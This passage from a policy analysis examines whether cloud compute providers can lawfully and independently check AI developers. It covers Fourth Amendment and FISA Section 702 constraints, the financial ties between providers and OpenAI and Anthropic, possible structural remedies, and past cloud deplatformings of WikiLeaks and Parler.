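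The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had shown them to the bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same reasoning to the numbers a robbery suspect had dialled, which his telephone company recorded for police who had no warrant. *Smith* later served as a precedent supporting the bulk collection of call records.

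The Court narrowed the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It ruled that police had conducted a search when they obtained seven days of records showing which masts a suspect's mobile phone had used. These records revealed far more than a list of dialled numbers, and nobody can carry a phone without creating them.

In June 2026, the Supreme Court extended this protection in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) to two hours of location data that a robbery suspect had allowed Google to collect. The majority compared the data to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) predicts that courts could apply this reasoning to much of what people keep in the cloud, but notes that *Smith* and *Miller* are still good law.

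### Lu's argument against looking inside

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) applied these rules to AI shortly before *Chatrie*. Lu starts with what customers can reasonably expect. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers keep their own encryption keys, offer confidential computing, and promise not to look at customers' data except in limited circumstances. Lu compares a customer who uses these protections to someone who locks papers in a briefcase.

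The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a right to privacy, because it resembles writing in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment had never protected. Lu answers that anyone can learn a language, but an encryption key is practically impossible to guess. The disagreement may not matter much for cloud customers. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), filed in *Chatrie*, supported the government but accepted that people have rights in "virtual private lockers" online. A customer's training data and model would fit that description well, encrypted or not.

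Lu expects courts to treat usage records, such as chip-hours, payment details and login addresses, like the dialled numbers in *Smith v. Maryland*, because the provider records them for its own business.

The Fourth Amendment restricts a company that searches customers' files as an agent of the government, but not one that searches them for its own reasons. Courts disagree about how to tell the difference. Some ask whether officials knew about the search and whether the company mainly wanted to help them. Others ask whether the law compelled the search.

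Cases about images of child sexual abuse may show when monitoring customers makes a company a government agent. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to look for them. Several appeals courts have therefore held that companies which choose to scan their customers' files are not government agents. By the same reasoning, a provider could report a dangerous training run it already knew about without becoming an agent. Lu thinks a duty to search customers' data for such runs would probably make the provider an agent, particularly since no large provider is known to search for them now.

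After a private search, officials need a warrant to search further than the company did. A provider's software might flag a training job as malicious, and the provider might send the files to the government without anyone opening them. In similar cases, two federal appeals courts have required officials to get a warrant before opening the files, while two others have let them do so without one.

A provider might try to avoid these problems by writing monitoring into its terms of service. Some courts have treated agreeing to such terms as consent to a search, but others have ruled that customers keep their rights. Lu thinks the current terms of the three largest clouds are probably too vague to count as consent. The question may soon reach the Supreme Court. In October 2026, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues asked it in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to decide whether terms that let a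 company review and disclose a user's files also allow the government to search them without a warrant.

Lu's last objection rests on the First Amendment, which protects companies from having to express views they do not hold. The government can usually require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts if the burden is reasonable. It could therefore require a provider to report that a customer used 50,000 chips for 90 days, but perhaps not that the customer's model could help with cyberattacks, because that is the provider's opinion. Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would be unconstitutional, since courts have treated some computer code as speech and the new code would contradict the company's public promises about privacy.

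### How strong is the constitutional objection?

The simplest reply, which Lu herself offers, is to limit reports to the customer identities and compute usage that providers already record. The Supreme Court upheld similar record-keeping and reporting duties for banks in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Lu acknowledges, however, that the easiest things to measure may not be the best guide to danger.

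Her objection to the 2024 proposal on foreign customers is less convincing. She argues that it would have pushed providers to examine models and training data, because it covered only models with potentially harmful abilities. But she concedes that it required providers only to report what they knew, not to scan anything. The proposal was vague, but it probably didn't make providers government agents.

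The Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches. If a regulator has good evidence about one developer, it can ask a judge for a warrant. A warrant may be difficult to get if training a dangerous model breaks no criminal law, but in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) the Supreme Court allowed a more flexible kind for building-safety inspections. Congress could try to create something similar for AI. The Constitution therefore seems to be a serious obstacle to scanning every customer, but a much smaller one to inspecting a particular project.

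The free-speech objection is the weakest part of the argument. Most software performs a function, and if every order to change it were compelled speech, courts might have to strike down ordinary rules on product safety or accounting. No court settled the question in Apple's San Bernardino case. A government could avoid the objection by forbidding providers to offer confidential computing to their largest customers. That would weaken security but would not require anyone to write new code.

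Power readings and other detailed measurements fall between billing records and content. The provider collects them to run its machines, which suggests that *Smith* applies. But these measurements can reveal what a customer is doing, and courts have sometimes protected them. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city utility in Illinois conducted a search when it recorded homes' electricity use every 15 minutes, though the court found the search reasonable. Courts may be less protective of a company renting thousands of chips than of people in their homes.

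### The 2024 law and the status of Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. The surveillance court approved general procedures once a year, and the government then sent directives to companies without asking a judge about each target. The government had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

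The government could send directives only to an "electronic communication service provider". The original definition covered carriers, email services, companies offering the public computer storage or processing, and other communication companies with access to messages. It probably already included most cloud companies.

In 2022 one company persuaded the surveillance court that some of its services fell outside the definition, according to ODNI's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order*. An appeals court agreed in 2023 but said that Congress could update the law to fit the modern internet (Haska, 2024).

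The published rulings conceal the company's identity and business, but The New York Times reported in April 2024 that the case concerned data centres for cloud computing. When Senator Mark Warner, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described the case to the Senate, he spoke about data centres where traffic from different networks mixes. A company that runs such a data centre might have access to a lot of traffic without offering a communications service itself.

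Congress widened the definition that month to cover any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Congress exempted homes, restaurants, community facilities and public accommodation such as hotels.

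Civil liberties groups objected that this could include almost any business with a wifi router. In a letter published by the Brennan Center (2024), 25 organisations warned that a business unable to separate one target's messages from the rest might have to give the NSA direct access to its equipment. They asked the government to confirm publicly that it wanted the change for data centres, so that Congress could write a narrower law. The Biden administration had promised in writing to use the new category only for the type of company in the court case. That promise, like Forrestal's assurance to the telegraph companies in 1947, did not bind later administrations.

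Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives remain valid until their own expiry dates. Lawmakers say the surveillance court gave its latest one-year approval in March 2026, and the Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Until then, companies can still challenge directives, and the court can hold them in contempt if they disobey its orders. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target.

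In November 2026, senior intelligence officials and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, even though the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform it. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November.

Section 702 does not allow the government to target an American AI developer. But a foreign laboratory that rents American machines could be a target if its work had intelligence value, and the agencies would also collect its messages to American partners. A safety law that required the provider to keep copies of prompts or files for a regulator could make more of that material available to the intelligence agencies.

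### The wiretap systems that hackers reached

Any access a provider builds for officials can also attract intruders. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires American telephone carriers to build their networks so that they can carry out wiretaps. In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several carriers, including AT&T and Verizon, and might have reached the systems that handle court-approved wiretaps.

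On 13 November 2024, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in a joint statement that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people (mostly in government or politics), and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. The copied information could be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because it might reveal which of its agents the FBI was watching. By the end of December, the White House had counted nine affected carriers.

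The joint statement did not say that the hackers had entered through the wiretap systems. In August 2025, American and allied agencies described related break-ins that used known flaws in network routers. The public evidence shows that hackers copied sensitive wiretap-related information, but not that the 1994 law caused the break-ins. The stolen call records were ordinary business records that the carriers would have kept even without the law.

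The case is still a strong warning against giving providers a way to decrypt customers' work. Such a tool could expose models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, while a leaked list of chip-hours would reveal commercial plans but not the models. Even the 1994 law does not require carriers to decrypt messages when only the customer holds the key. After the break-ins, CISA advised senior officials and other likely targets to use end-to-end encrypted messaging so that a compromised carrier could not read their messages.

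### Foreign customers

Foreign customers have less legal protection than American ones and more reason to distrust American monitoring. Civil liberties groups want Congress to add a warrant requirement to Section 702, but it would cover searches for Americans' communications, not those of foreigners abroad.

The EU's highest court objected to this difference in July 2020, when it struck down Privacy Shield, an agreement that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. The court found that Section 702 did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no adequate way to challenge it. A lower EU court upheld a replacement agreement in September 2025. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, though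 he said this had never happened.

A foreign AI developer might reasonably worry that a safety report to the Commerce Department would also help American trade negotiators or its American competitors, and move to a cloud provider in its own country. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report foreign customers to the customers' own governments, which could reassure some allies. But this would be a poor solution for customers who have more to fear from their own government.

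### What each safeguard would prevent

| Safeguard | What it would help prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants | Officials reading a developer's code or data without good evidence | Routine reports of usage, which probably need no warrant |
| Limits on reuse | A safety report reaching tax, immigration or intelligence officials | Misuse by the safety regulator itself |
| Notice to customers | Errors and secret demands that the customer could have contested | Harm that occurs before the notice arrives |
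| Public statistics | Monitoring that expands without anyone noticing | Abuse of a single customer |
| A right to challenge orders | Demands that exceed the government's legal powers | Lawful demands that are merely unwise |

Warrants work best for the contents of a customer's work, but even there, how well they limit a search depends on their wording. In *Chatrie*, a judge approved a warrant that let police choose which phones to investigate further. Police first asked for more data on all 19 phones they had found, then narrowed the request to nine because Google insisted, and eventually received three people's names.

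For usage records, limits on reuse matter most. Courts probably won't protect those records, so Lu's compromise avoids constitutional trouble but leaves customers dependent on Congress for protection. Lawmakers would need to say which officials could see the reports, for what purposes and for how long. They would also have to override other agencies' powers to demand the same records, since those agencies could otherwise obtain them despite a promise of confidentiality.

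The dispute over Section 702 shows how hard it can be to control the reuse of collected data. The FBI searches messages collected under Section 702 for Americans' communications without a warrant. CSIS's *Section 702* defends this on the grounds that the government may read information it already lawfully owns. Critics reply that the government obtained the messages by targeting foreigners and should not use them to avoid getting a warrant for an American.

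Public statistics have better informed that argument. The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, after tighter rules took effect. But Goitein (2026) told Congress that the true number may be much higher because the FBI did not track every search. A compute regulator should therefore have an outside auditor check its figures, and those figures should include how often other agencies ask for its reports.

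Telling customers about an order would let them defend themselves instead of relying on the provider. Investigators sometimes need to delay this, but a judge could set a deadline for telling the customer. A provider's right to challenge orders is still useful when customers don't know about them, as the data-centre company showed in 2022. Congress later changed the law and undid its victory, but the change at least forced a public debate about which companies should have to help with surveillance.

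The most dependable protection is for providers not to hold sensitive data. In July 2025 Google moved its users' location histories onto their own devices, and it says it can no longer answer demands like the one in *Chatrie*. A compute provider could similarly keep the monthly totals a regulator needs and delete the detailed measurements behind them soon afterward. Investigators would then have less evidence if something went wrong, so lawmakers might reasonably require a provider to preserve those measurements once it had specific grounds to suspect a customer.

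## Are compute providers independent of the AI developers they would check?

The largest AI developers do not have a fully independent compute provider. Google, Meta and SpaceX train models in data centres they own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute, but most of their suppliers have invested in them or compete with them, and several do both. Smaller developers are more likely to have a provider with no other interest in their success.

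### Where the main developers get their computing capacity

| Developer | Main sources of compute | Connection to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's data centres | Same company |
| Meta | Its own data centres, plus some rented capacity | Same company, except for the rented part |
| SpaceX | Its Colossus data centres | Same company |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave | Microsoft and Amazon own shares in OpenAI, Oracle is its partner in a joint venture, and OpenAI has invested in CoreWeave |
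| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX | The first three have invested in Anthropic, and all four develop competing models |
| Smaller developers | Large or specialist clouds | Often none |

When a developer owns its machines, hardly anyone except its own staff and the government can switch them off. SpaceX, for example, has no outside provider for the models it trains at Colossus 2, its largest site. Meta rents some machines but decides which projects to run on them, so it could use its own buildings for a project that might worry an outside provider.

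AI developers can also invest in their compute providers. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) lists OpenAI among CoreWeave's investors. It also describes Stargate, a venture that has investment from both OpenAI and Oracle and builds data centres only for OpenAI.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic are worth to their suppliers

Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of its cloud services. Other investors have bought shares since, so Microsoft's stake has probably fallen, but its income from OpenAI is still rising. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that this income was $24.1 billion in the year to 30 June 2026, and that OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at that date. In the next quarter the income was $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. That was more than Microsoft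 made from Xbox or from search and advertising, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). An analysis reported in August in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) attributes around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI.

Amazon is a newer partner. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to spend $38 billion on Amazon's cloud over seven years. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced in February that Amazon would invest $50 billion, and the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank $30 billion each. By 31 July Amazon had paid the full amount and held roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times. Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) reported a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November,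 at which that stake would be worth about $60 billion. News reports in September 2025 put OpenAI's contract with Oracle at $300 billion over about five years, more than either cloud agreement. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025.

Anthropic has deliberately spread its work across more suppliers. In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In April 2026, Amazon invested $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud in the next decade, and that Amazon had booked a $16.8 billion pre-tax gain on its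 Anthropic holding in the first three months of the year. Amazon therefore gained more on paper in one quarter than the roughly $10 billion it can expect to bill Anthropic in an average year.

The size of Amazon's stake in Anthropic is uncertain. Fortune cited estimates in the mid-to-high teens of percent, but contracts that Anthropic published in October cap it at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Either the estimates were too high or new shares have diluted the stake. Google owned 14% of Anthropic in March 2025.

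By mid-2026 Anthropic had agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Their combined capacity is about twelve times what CoreWeave had running at the end of 2025, although contracted capacity may not yet have power or permits, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion in October 2026. A companion article to Rijo's gives $269 billion for its contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

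These investors cannot simply tell Anthropic what to do. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in preparation for selling shares to the public, states that its business partners are the main holders of a class of non-voting shares. The founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can choose a majority of the board. This protects Anthropic from its suppliers but does not make them more independent of Anthropic, because they still lose money if its value falls.

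Some of the contracts also tie funding to growth. According to Rijo, Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, and some of Amazon's money depends on amounts of computing capacity. The published versions don't show the figures. If a provider paused one of Anthropic's large projects, Anthropic might therefore lose funding as well as time, which would give it good reason to fight the decision.

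### What a partnership lets the provider see and do

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to supply information about their partnerships. Its staff reported their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The companies' information goes up to September 2024, and staff did not disclose which company had written what. The report is therefore better evidence of what such contracts can contain than of any company's current terms.

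The contracts gave providers far more information than billing records do. In at least one partnership, employees of one company could spend most of their time working inside the other. At least one provider saw its partner's weekly revenue and customer numbers, and some had direct access to the specifications of new models and the methods for developing them. A provider with that access could learn what a model can do during development, when an ordinary provider knows least about it.

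But the providers wanted this information for commercial reasons. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, and another planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. FTC staff worried that providers could use what they learned to compete with their partners. A developer with the same worry might share less with its provider, or refuse to disclose safety problems unless the law required it.

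Partners also had some influence over developers' decisions. At least one contract gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. These arrangements could let a provider raise concerns privately before a problem became serious, but outsiders would rarely know whether it had.

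Exclusive contracts make it harder for a developer to leave a cloud provider. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in July 2019, and changes to OpenAI's public code suggest it was still moving to Microsoft's machines 17 months later. Amazon's and Google's own AI chips were available only through their clouds, so a developer that relied on those chips would have to rewrite some of its software before switching providers. OpenAI's later deals with Amazon and Oracle have made it less dependent on Microsoft. This is good for competition, but it also means no single provider can now stop all its work.

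A partner may also have the right to continue the developer's work. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Under that arrangement, Microsoft could have cut off OpenAI and kept developing the same technology, so the suspension would not necessarily have removed the danger.

A close partnership with an AI developer makes a compute provider better informed and, if the contract is exclusive, more powerful, but it also gives the provider less reason to use that power.

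The FTC report did not find that any company had broken the law, and Britain's competition authority closed its own inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman, describes the FTC report's significance as uncertain under the Trump administration.

### Would a provider act against its partner?

Suppose Microsoft learned that OpenAI was about to start a large training run without the safety tests it had promised. Suspending OpenAI's whole account would cost Microsoft about $109 million a day at the latest quarter's rate, reduce the value of its shares and perhaps disrupt Microsoft products that use OpenAI's models. Pausing only the training run would cost much less, because OpenAI could keep serving its users and the idle chips could do other work. A provider is therefore more likely to agree to a narrow, temporary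 measure than to expel a partner, and lawmakers who want providers to act should give them that option.

The loss from a suspension may also be smaller than it appears. According to the FTC, one provider wrote in an internal document that it could resell the capacity or use it internally if its partner ran out of money. That is plausible while chips are scarce, but reselling capacity does not replace lost shares or products. Several gigawatts would also be harder to resell than a few thousand chips.

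Amazon and Microsoft have now each invested in two competing developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. If Amazon restricted OpenAI, some of OpenAI's customers would probably move to Anthropic, and Amazon would recover part of its loss. Holding both investments makes it easier for Amazon to act against one developer, but gives it no reason to support a rule that would slow down both.

A provider that competes with the developer it would check has a different conflict of interest. SpaceX has no known stake in Anthropic, but it develops the competing Grok models. According to Your AI Reference (2026), which cites CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic is paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at its Colossus 1 data centre, and either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. SpaceX is therefore freer than Amazon to drop Anthropic. But if it did so on safety grounds,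 outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was worried about Anthropic's models or wanted the chips for its own.

Some evidence suggests that partnerships have left other developers short of machines, but it does not prove deliberate obstruction. Ramzanali writes that one of the largest providers gave its partner priority over a startup for scarce chips. The document he cites, which the FTC quotes, is less damning, because in it the provider complained in 2023 that it could not serve startups that needed short bursts of capacity and were unable to sign long contracts.

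Most of the conditions under which companies have resisted governments are missing when a compute provider has to check an AI developer. Companies resisted most often when officials lacked legal authority and a court could settle the matter. An AI developer normally has a contract entitling it to use the provider's machines, so a provider that suspends it without a clear breach may have the weaker legal case. Companies were also more cautious about cooperating when it could expose them to lawsuits, but current American law gives a provider little reason to fear liability for a domestic customer's reckless training run. Refusing service would be very expensive, and the provider would get little public credit for stopping a project that nobody outside had heard about.

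Some providers would gain from winning, which is the only condition that clearly holds. A provider with its own models benefits when a competitor slows down. But this gives it a reason to act against competitors whether or not they are dangerous, and no reason to act against its own developers.

### Can the checks work despite these ties?

A law can require an integrated company to act against its commercial interests, just as it requires banks to report profitable customers, but the penalties have to be large enough. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have capped cluster operators' fines at $10 million, which Microsoft receives in revenue from OpenAI in a little over two hours. TD Bank's penalties of about $3 billion would equal roughly four weeks of that revenue. These comparisons exaggerate the imbalance because they use revenue rather than profit, but a fine of a few million dollars would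 still be a minor expense.

Penalties that increase while the violation continues would work better. If a court fined Microsoft $250,000 a day and doubled the amount every week, as the government proposed for Yahoo, the daily fine would exceed Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI in the tenth week. Ten weeks is a long time in a training run, so the starting amount would have to be higher. Restricting a provider's access to new chips, or prosecuting managers who hide violations, might be more effective than either kind of fine.

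The law must also require something outsiders can verify. Investigators can compare a provider's chip counts with purchase and electricity records, but they will find it much harder to prove that the provider accepted an implausible explanation from its partner. An integrated company could obey every reporting rule and still give its own developers the benefit of the doubt, so someone else should make the difficult judgments.

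The argument from reputation and liability is more mixed. If one of Anthropic's models caused a disaster, Amazon could lose much of its investment and would face questions about why it had supplied the machines. An investor may therefore have more reason than a mere supplier to prevent disasters. But an investor would usually rather fix a problem quietly than report it, because a public warning could also lower the value of its investment. Amazon also cannot lose more on its shares than it invested, but it receives part of any gains. If a project had a good chance of making Amazon tens of billions of dollars and a small chance of causing far greater harm to everyone else, it could be in Amazon's financial interest to go ahead.

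Cloud providers are best placed to check smaller developers. A large provider would lose little revenue by refusing a startup that spends a few million dollars a year, and it probably has no shares in the startup to protect, so it could enforce identity checks and basic safety rules fairly strictly. These checks would cover many companies that might copy a dangerous new ability, but not the developers most likely to create it first.

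Cloud providers are becoming less independent of even their small customers. Ramzanali cites research which found that the three largest cloud companies invest in startups at rates comparable to the biggest venture capital firms. They also give startups free computing credits, sometimes on condition that the startups use no other cloud. A rule that assumed small customers were unconnected to their providers would soon be out of date. A better rule would require every provider to disclose its investments in the customers it has to check.

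### Remedies

| Remedy | How it could make checks more independent | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cloud and AI businesses | The provider would have no models of its own to favour | Breaking up some of the world's largest companies | The provider still depends on a few huge customers |
| Treat the cloud as a public utility | A regulator would set prices and grounds for refusing service | New regulators, and less freedom for providers | Providers may have to serve a customer they distrust |
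| Publicly owned capacity | The operator would have no shares in the developer | Billions of dollars a year to match a private supplier | Leading developers do not use it, or the government has its own reasons to let them proceed |
| Internal separation and outside auditors | Staff who check customers would not answer to the AI business | Fairly low | The company still pays both the staff and the auditors |
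| Reports from chip makers and landlords | Another company could contradict the provider | Extra reporting and some loss of secrecy | The reporting companies have financial ties too |

Ramzanali's plan would make Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell their cloud businesses. It would bar a company that rents out infrastructure from owning the AI models and applications that depend on it, and the separated companies could not share staff or directors. A 1906 American law similarly separated railroads from the coal mines whose products they carried. Ramzanali argues that shareholders might benefit, since some customers hesitate to rent from a competitor.

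Separating cloud businesses from AI developers would stop providers favouring their own models, but it would do less to reduce their fear of losing a customer. CoreWeave does not develop leading AI models, yet its debts and long contracts make it as unlikely as Microsoft to drop a large client. Lawmakers would also have to cover minority holdings, or an independent Amazon cloud could keep its shares in Anthropic. Ramzanali's plan exempts companies that run data centres only for themselves, such as Meta, so Google, if forced to sell its cloud business, might build private data centres for its own models and still have no outside provider.

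*Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) proposes that state commissions supervise cloud companies much as they supervise electricity suppliers. The commissions would enforce open pricing, equal treatment and compatibility between clouds, making it harder for a provider to give its partner secret discounts or obstruct a competitor. Nie and colleagues also object to cloud companies cutting off customers on their own authority, so their plan would remove some of the discretion that makes a provider an independent check.

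A utility can still refuse unsafe customers if the rules allow it, as an electricity company can disconnect a building with dangerous wiring. But state commissions have little experience with training runs, and fifty of them might disagree about which runs are unsafe. A federal regulator would be more practical. The provider would give the regulator facts and carry out the regulator's decisions.

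A publicly owned cloud could attach safety conditions to the use of its machines without needing to protect profits. Ramzanali mentions a plan for a national computing reserve and later proposals to create a public cloud under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government expand the supply of goods important to national security. Hosting a leading developer would be expensive, since Anthropic pays SpaceX about $15 billion a year for only part of the capacity it uses.

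A smaller public cloud would be useful for researchers and for testing models, but a developer could avoid its conditions by renting elsewhere. A larger one would create a different conflict of interest. The government might want a model for its armed forces, or want to stay ahead of China, and so might be as reluctant as a private investor to stop the project.

Internal separation would be much quicker. The staff who check customers could report directly to the board, control their own budget and keep customers' information away from the company's AI developers. Outside auditors could then test whether the arrangement worked, and the White House accord already commits several companies to hiring them. However, the company chooses and pays these auditors, which weakens the check. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other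 work, and it approved accounts that later proved badly misleading. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the auditors and forbidding them to sell the company anything else.

A regulator could check a compute provider's reports against those of chip makers and data-centre landlords. A chip maker knows how many chips it has sold to a company, and a landlord knows how much power those chips draw. A mismatch would give the regulator a reason to investigate. This could also work for developers that own their data centres, since even Google, which designs its own chips, depends on other companies to manufacture them.

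But several of these companies now have financial ties to AI developers as well. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave. According to Rijo, Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, at 9% interest in normal conditions, to cover what Anthropic owes it for chips. As a creditor, Broadcom would have a strong interest in Anthropic's continued growth. Landlords similarly depend on their tenants' rent.

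Electricity companies and chip manufacturers are probably less compromised than cloud providers because they do not usually own shares in AI developers, but they also know much less about what happens inside a data centre. Still, it is harder to hide a project from several companies with different interests than from one partner, and a reporting duty would be far easier to introduce than a break-up. If only one of these remedies were possible soon, a reporting duty would be a sensible choice, provided a regulator received the reports and had the authority to act on them.

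## When have cloud companies refused or cut off a customer?

Cloud companies' contracts already let them cut off customers who break their rules, and they have used this power in a few well-known cases. Amazon removed WikiLeaks in 2010 and the social network Parler in 2021, and Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit in 2025. None of the complaints involved training AI models, but the cases help show what makes a provider act and what the customer can do about it.

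| | WikiLeaks | Parler | Israeli military unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer did | Published leaked American diplomatic cables | Left up posts that encouraged violence | Reportedly stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls |
| How the provider learned of it | News coverage and questions from a senator's staff | Complaints about posts that anyone could read | A newspaper investigation |
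| Who pressed for action | Senator Joe Lieberman | Some Amazon employees, among others | Campaigners and some Microsoft employees |
| Rule the provider cited | Customers must control the rights to their content, which must not injure anyone | No illegal, harmful or offensive use | No mass surveillance of civilians |
| Speed | About a day after the senator's staff made contact | About a day after the final notice | 50 days after the newspaper report |
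| What the customer lost | Its whole account | Its whole account | Some storage and AI services |
| What it did next | Moved to a host in Sweden | Sued, and returned on a smaller provider after five weeks | Had reportedly moved the data already |

### WikiLeaks, 2010

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing about 250,000 American diplomatic cables. Attackers flooded its website with traffic, so it moved to Amazon's servers, which could withstand the traffic. The staff of Senator Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, then contacted Amazon, and the company closed the account about a day later. According to The Hindu, Lieberman announced that he would ask what Amazon and other providers would do to stop people using their services to distribute "stolen, classified information".

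Amazon denied that either the government or the attacks had influenced its decision. In a statement quoted in *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010), it said it did not screen customers in advance but expected them to follow its terms of service. It accused WikiLeaks of publishing material without holding the rights to it. According to CRN, Amazon also questioned whether WikiLeaks could have handled so many documents responsibly. The company worried that the cables might endanger human rights workers.

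Amazon's argument about rights was weak, because American law gives the federal government no copyright in its own documents, and several newspapers were publishing the same cables. The danger to people named in them was a better reason, but WikiLeaks had released only a small part of the collection by then, so Amazon was mostly judging what WikiLeaks might publish later. Given the timing, Lieberman's inquiry probably influenced the decision, though nobody has proved it. If it did, a senator got a publisher removed without a court ever considering whether the removal was justified.

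### Parler, 2021

In January 2021 Amazon cut off Parler, which it had hosted since 2018. Parler described itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter and preferred to remove as few posts as possible. The fullest account of the dispute is the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). Amazon told the court that it had complained to Parler repeatedly over several weeks about posts encouraging violence. After supporters of President Trump attacked the Capitol on 6 January, new users rushed to Parler, which admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might encourage violence. On 9 January Amazon told Parler it would suspend its account late the next day, and Parler went offline on the night of 10 January.

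Parler asked the court to order Amazon to restore its service while the case continued. It argued that the contract gave it 30 days to fix any serious breach. The contract had that clause, but the next one let Amazon terminate immediately if it had the right to suspend the customer, and any breach gave Amazon that right. Parler did not deny that some posts broke the rules. The judge therefore thought Parler was unlikely to win and refused the order on 21 January.

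The ruling gives providers a lot of freedom. Amazon's policy prohibited content that was "otherwise objectionable", and any large site that lets the public post will probably contain some. A provider with such a clause can choose which customers to enforce it against. Parler accused Amazon of enforcing its policy against Parler but not Twitter. The judge rejected the comparison because Amazon did not yet host Twitter's main service, so she did not have to decide whether a provider must treat similar customers alike.

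The judge accepted that being driven out of business could justify an urgent order, but noted that Parler had acknowledged money could make up for much of its loss. A court might treat an AI developer the same way. If damages could cover the cost of an interrupted training run, the developer might have to wait for a full trial, and by then its competitors would be far ahead.

Parler came back online in mid-February with SkySilk, a small Los Angeles provider, after at least six large providers had turned it down, according to PYMNTS. SkySilk's chief executive said the company did not condone hate but defended "the right to private judgment" (Turton, 2021, *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk*). Parler dropped its federal case against Amazon on 2 March and sued the company in state court instead.

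Amazon's decision to cut off Parler took it offline for five weeks, until it found another provider willing to host it. One willing provider would probably also be enough for a small AI developer, but not for a very large one.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military, 2025

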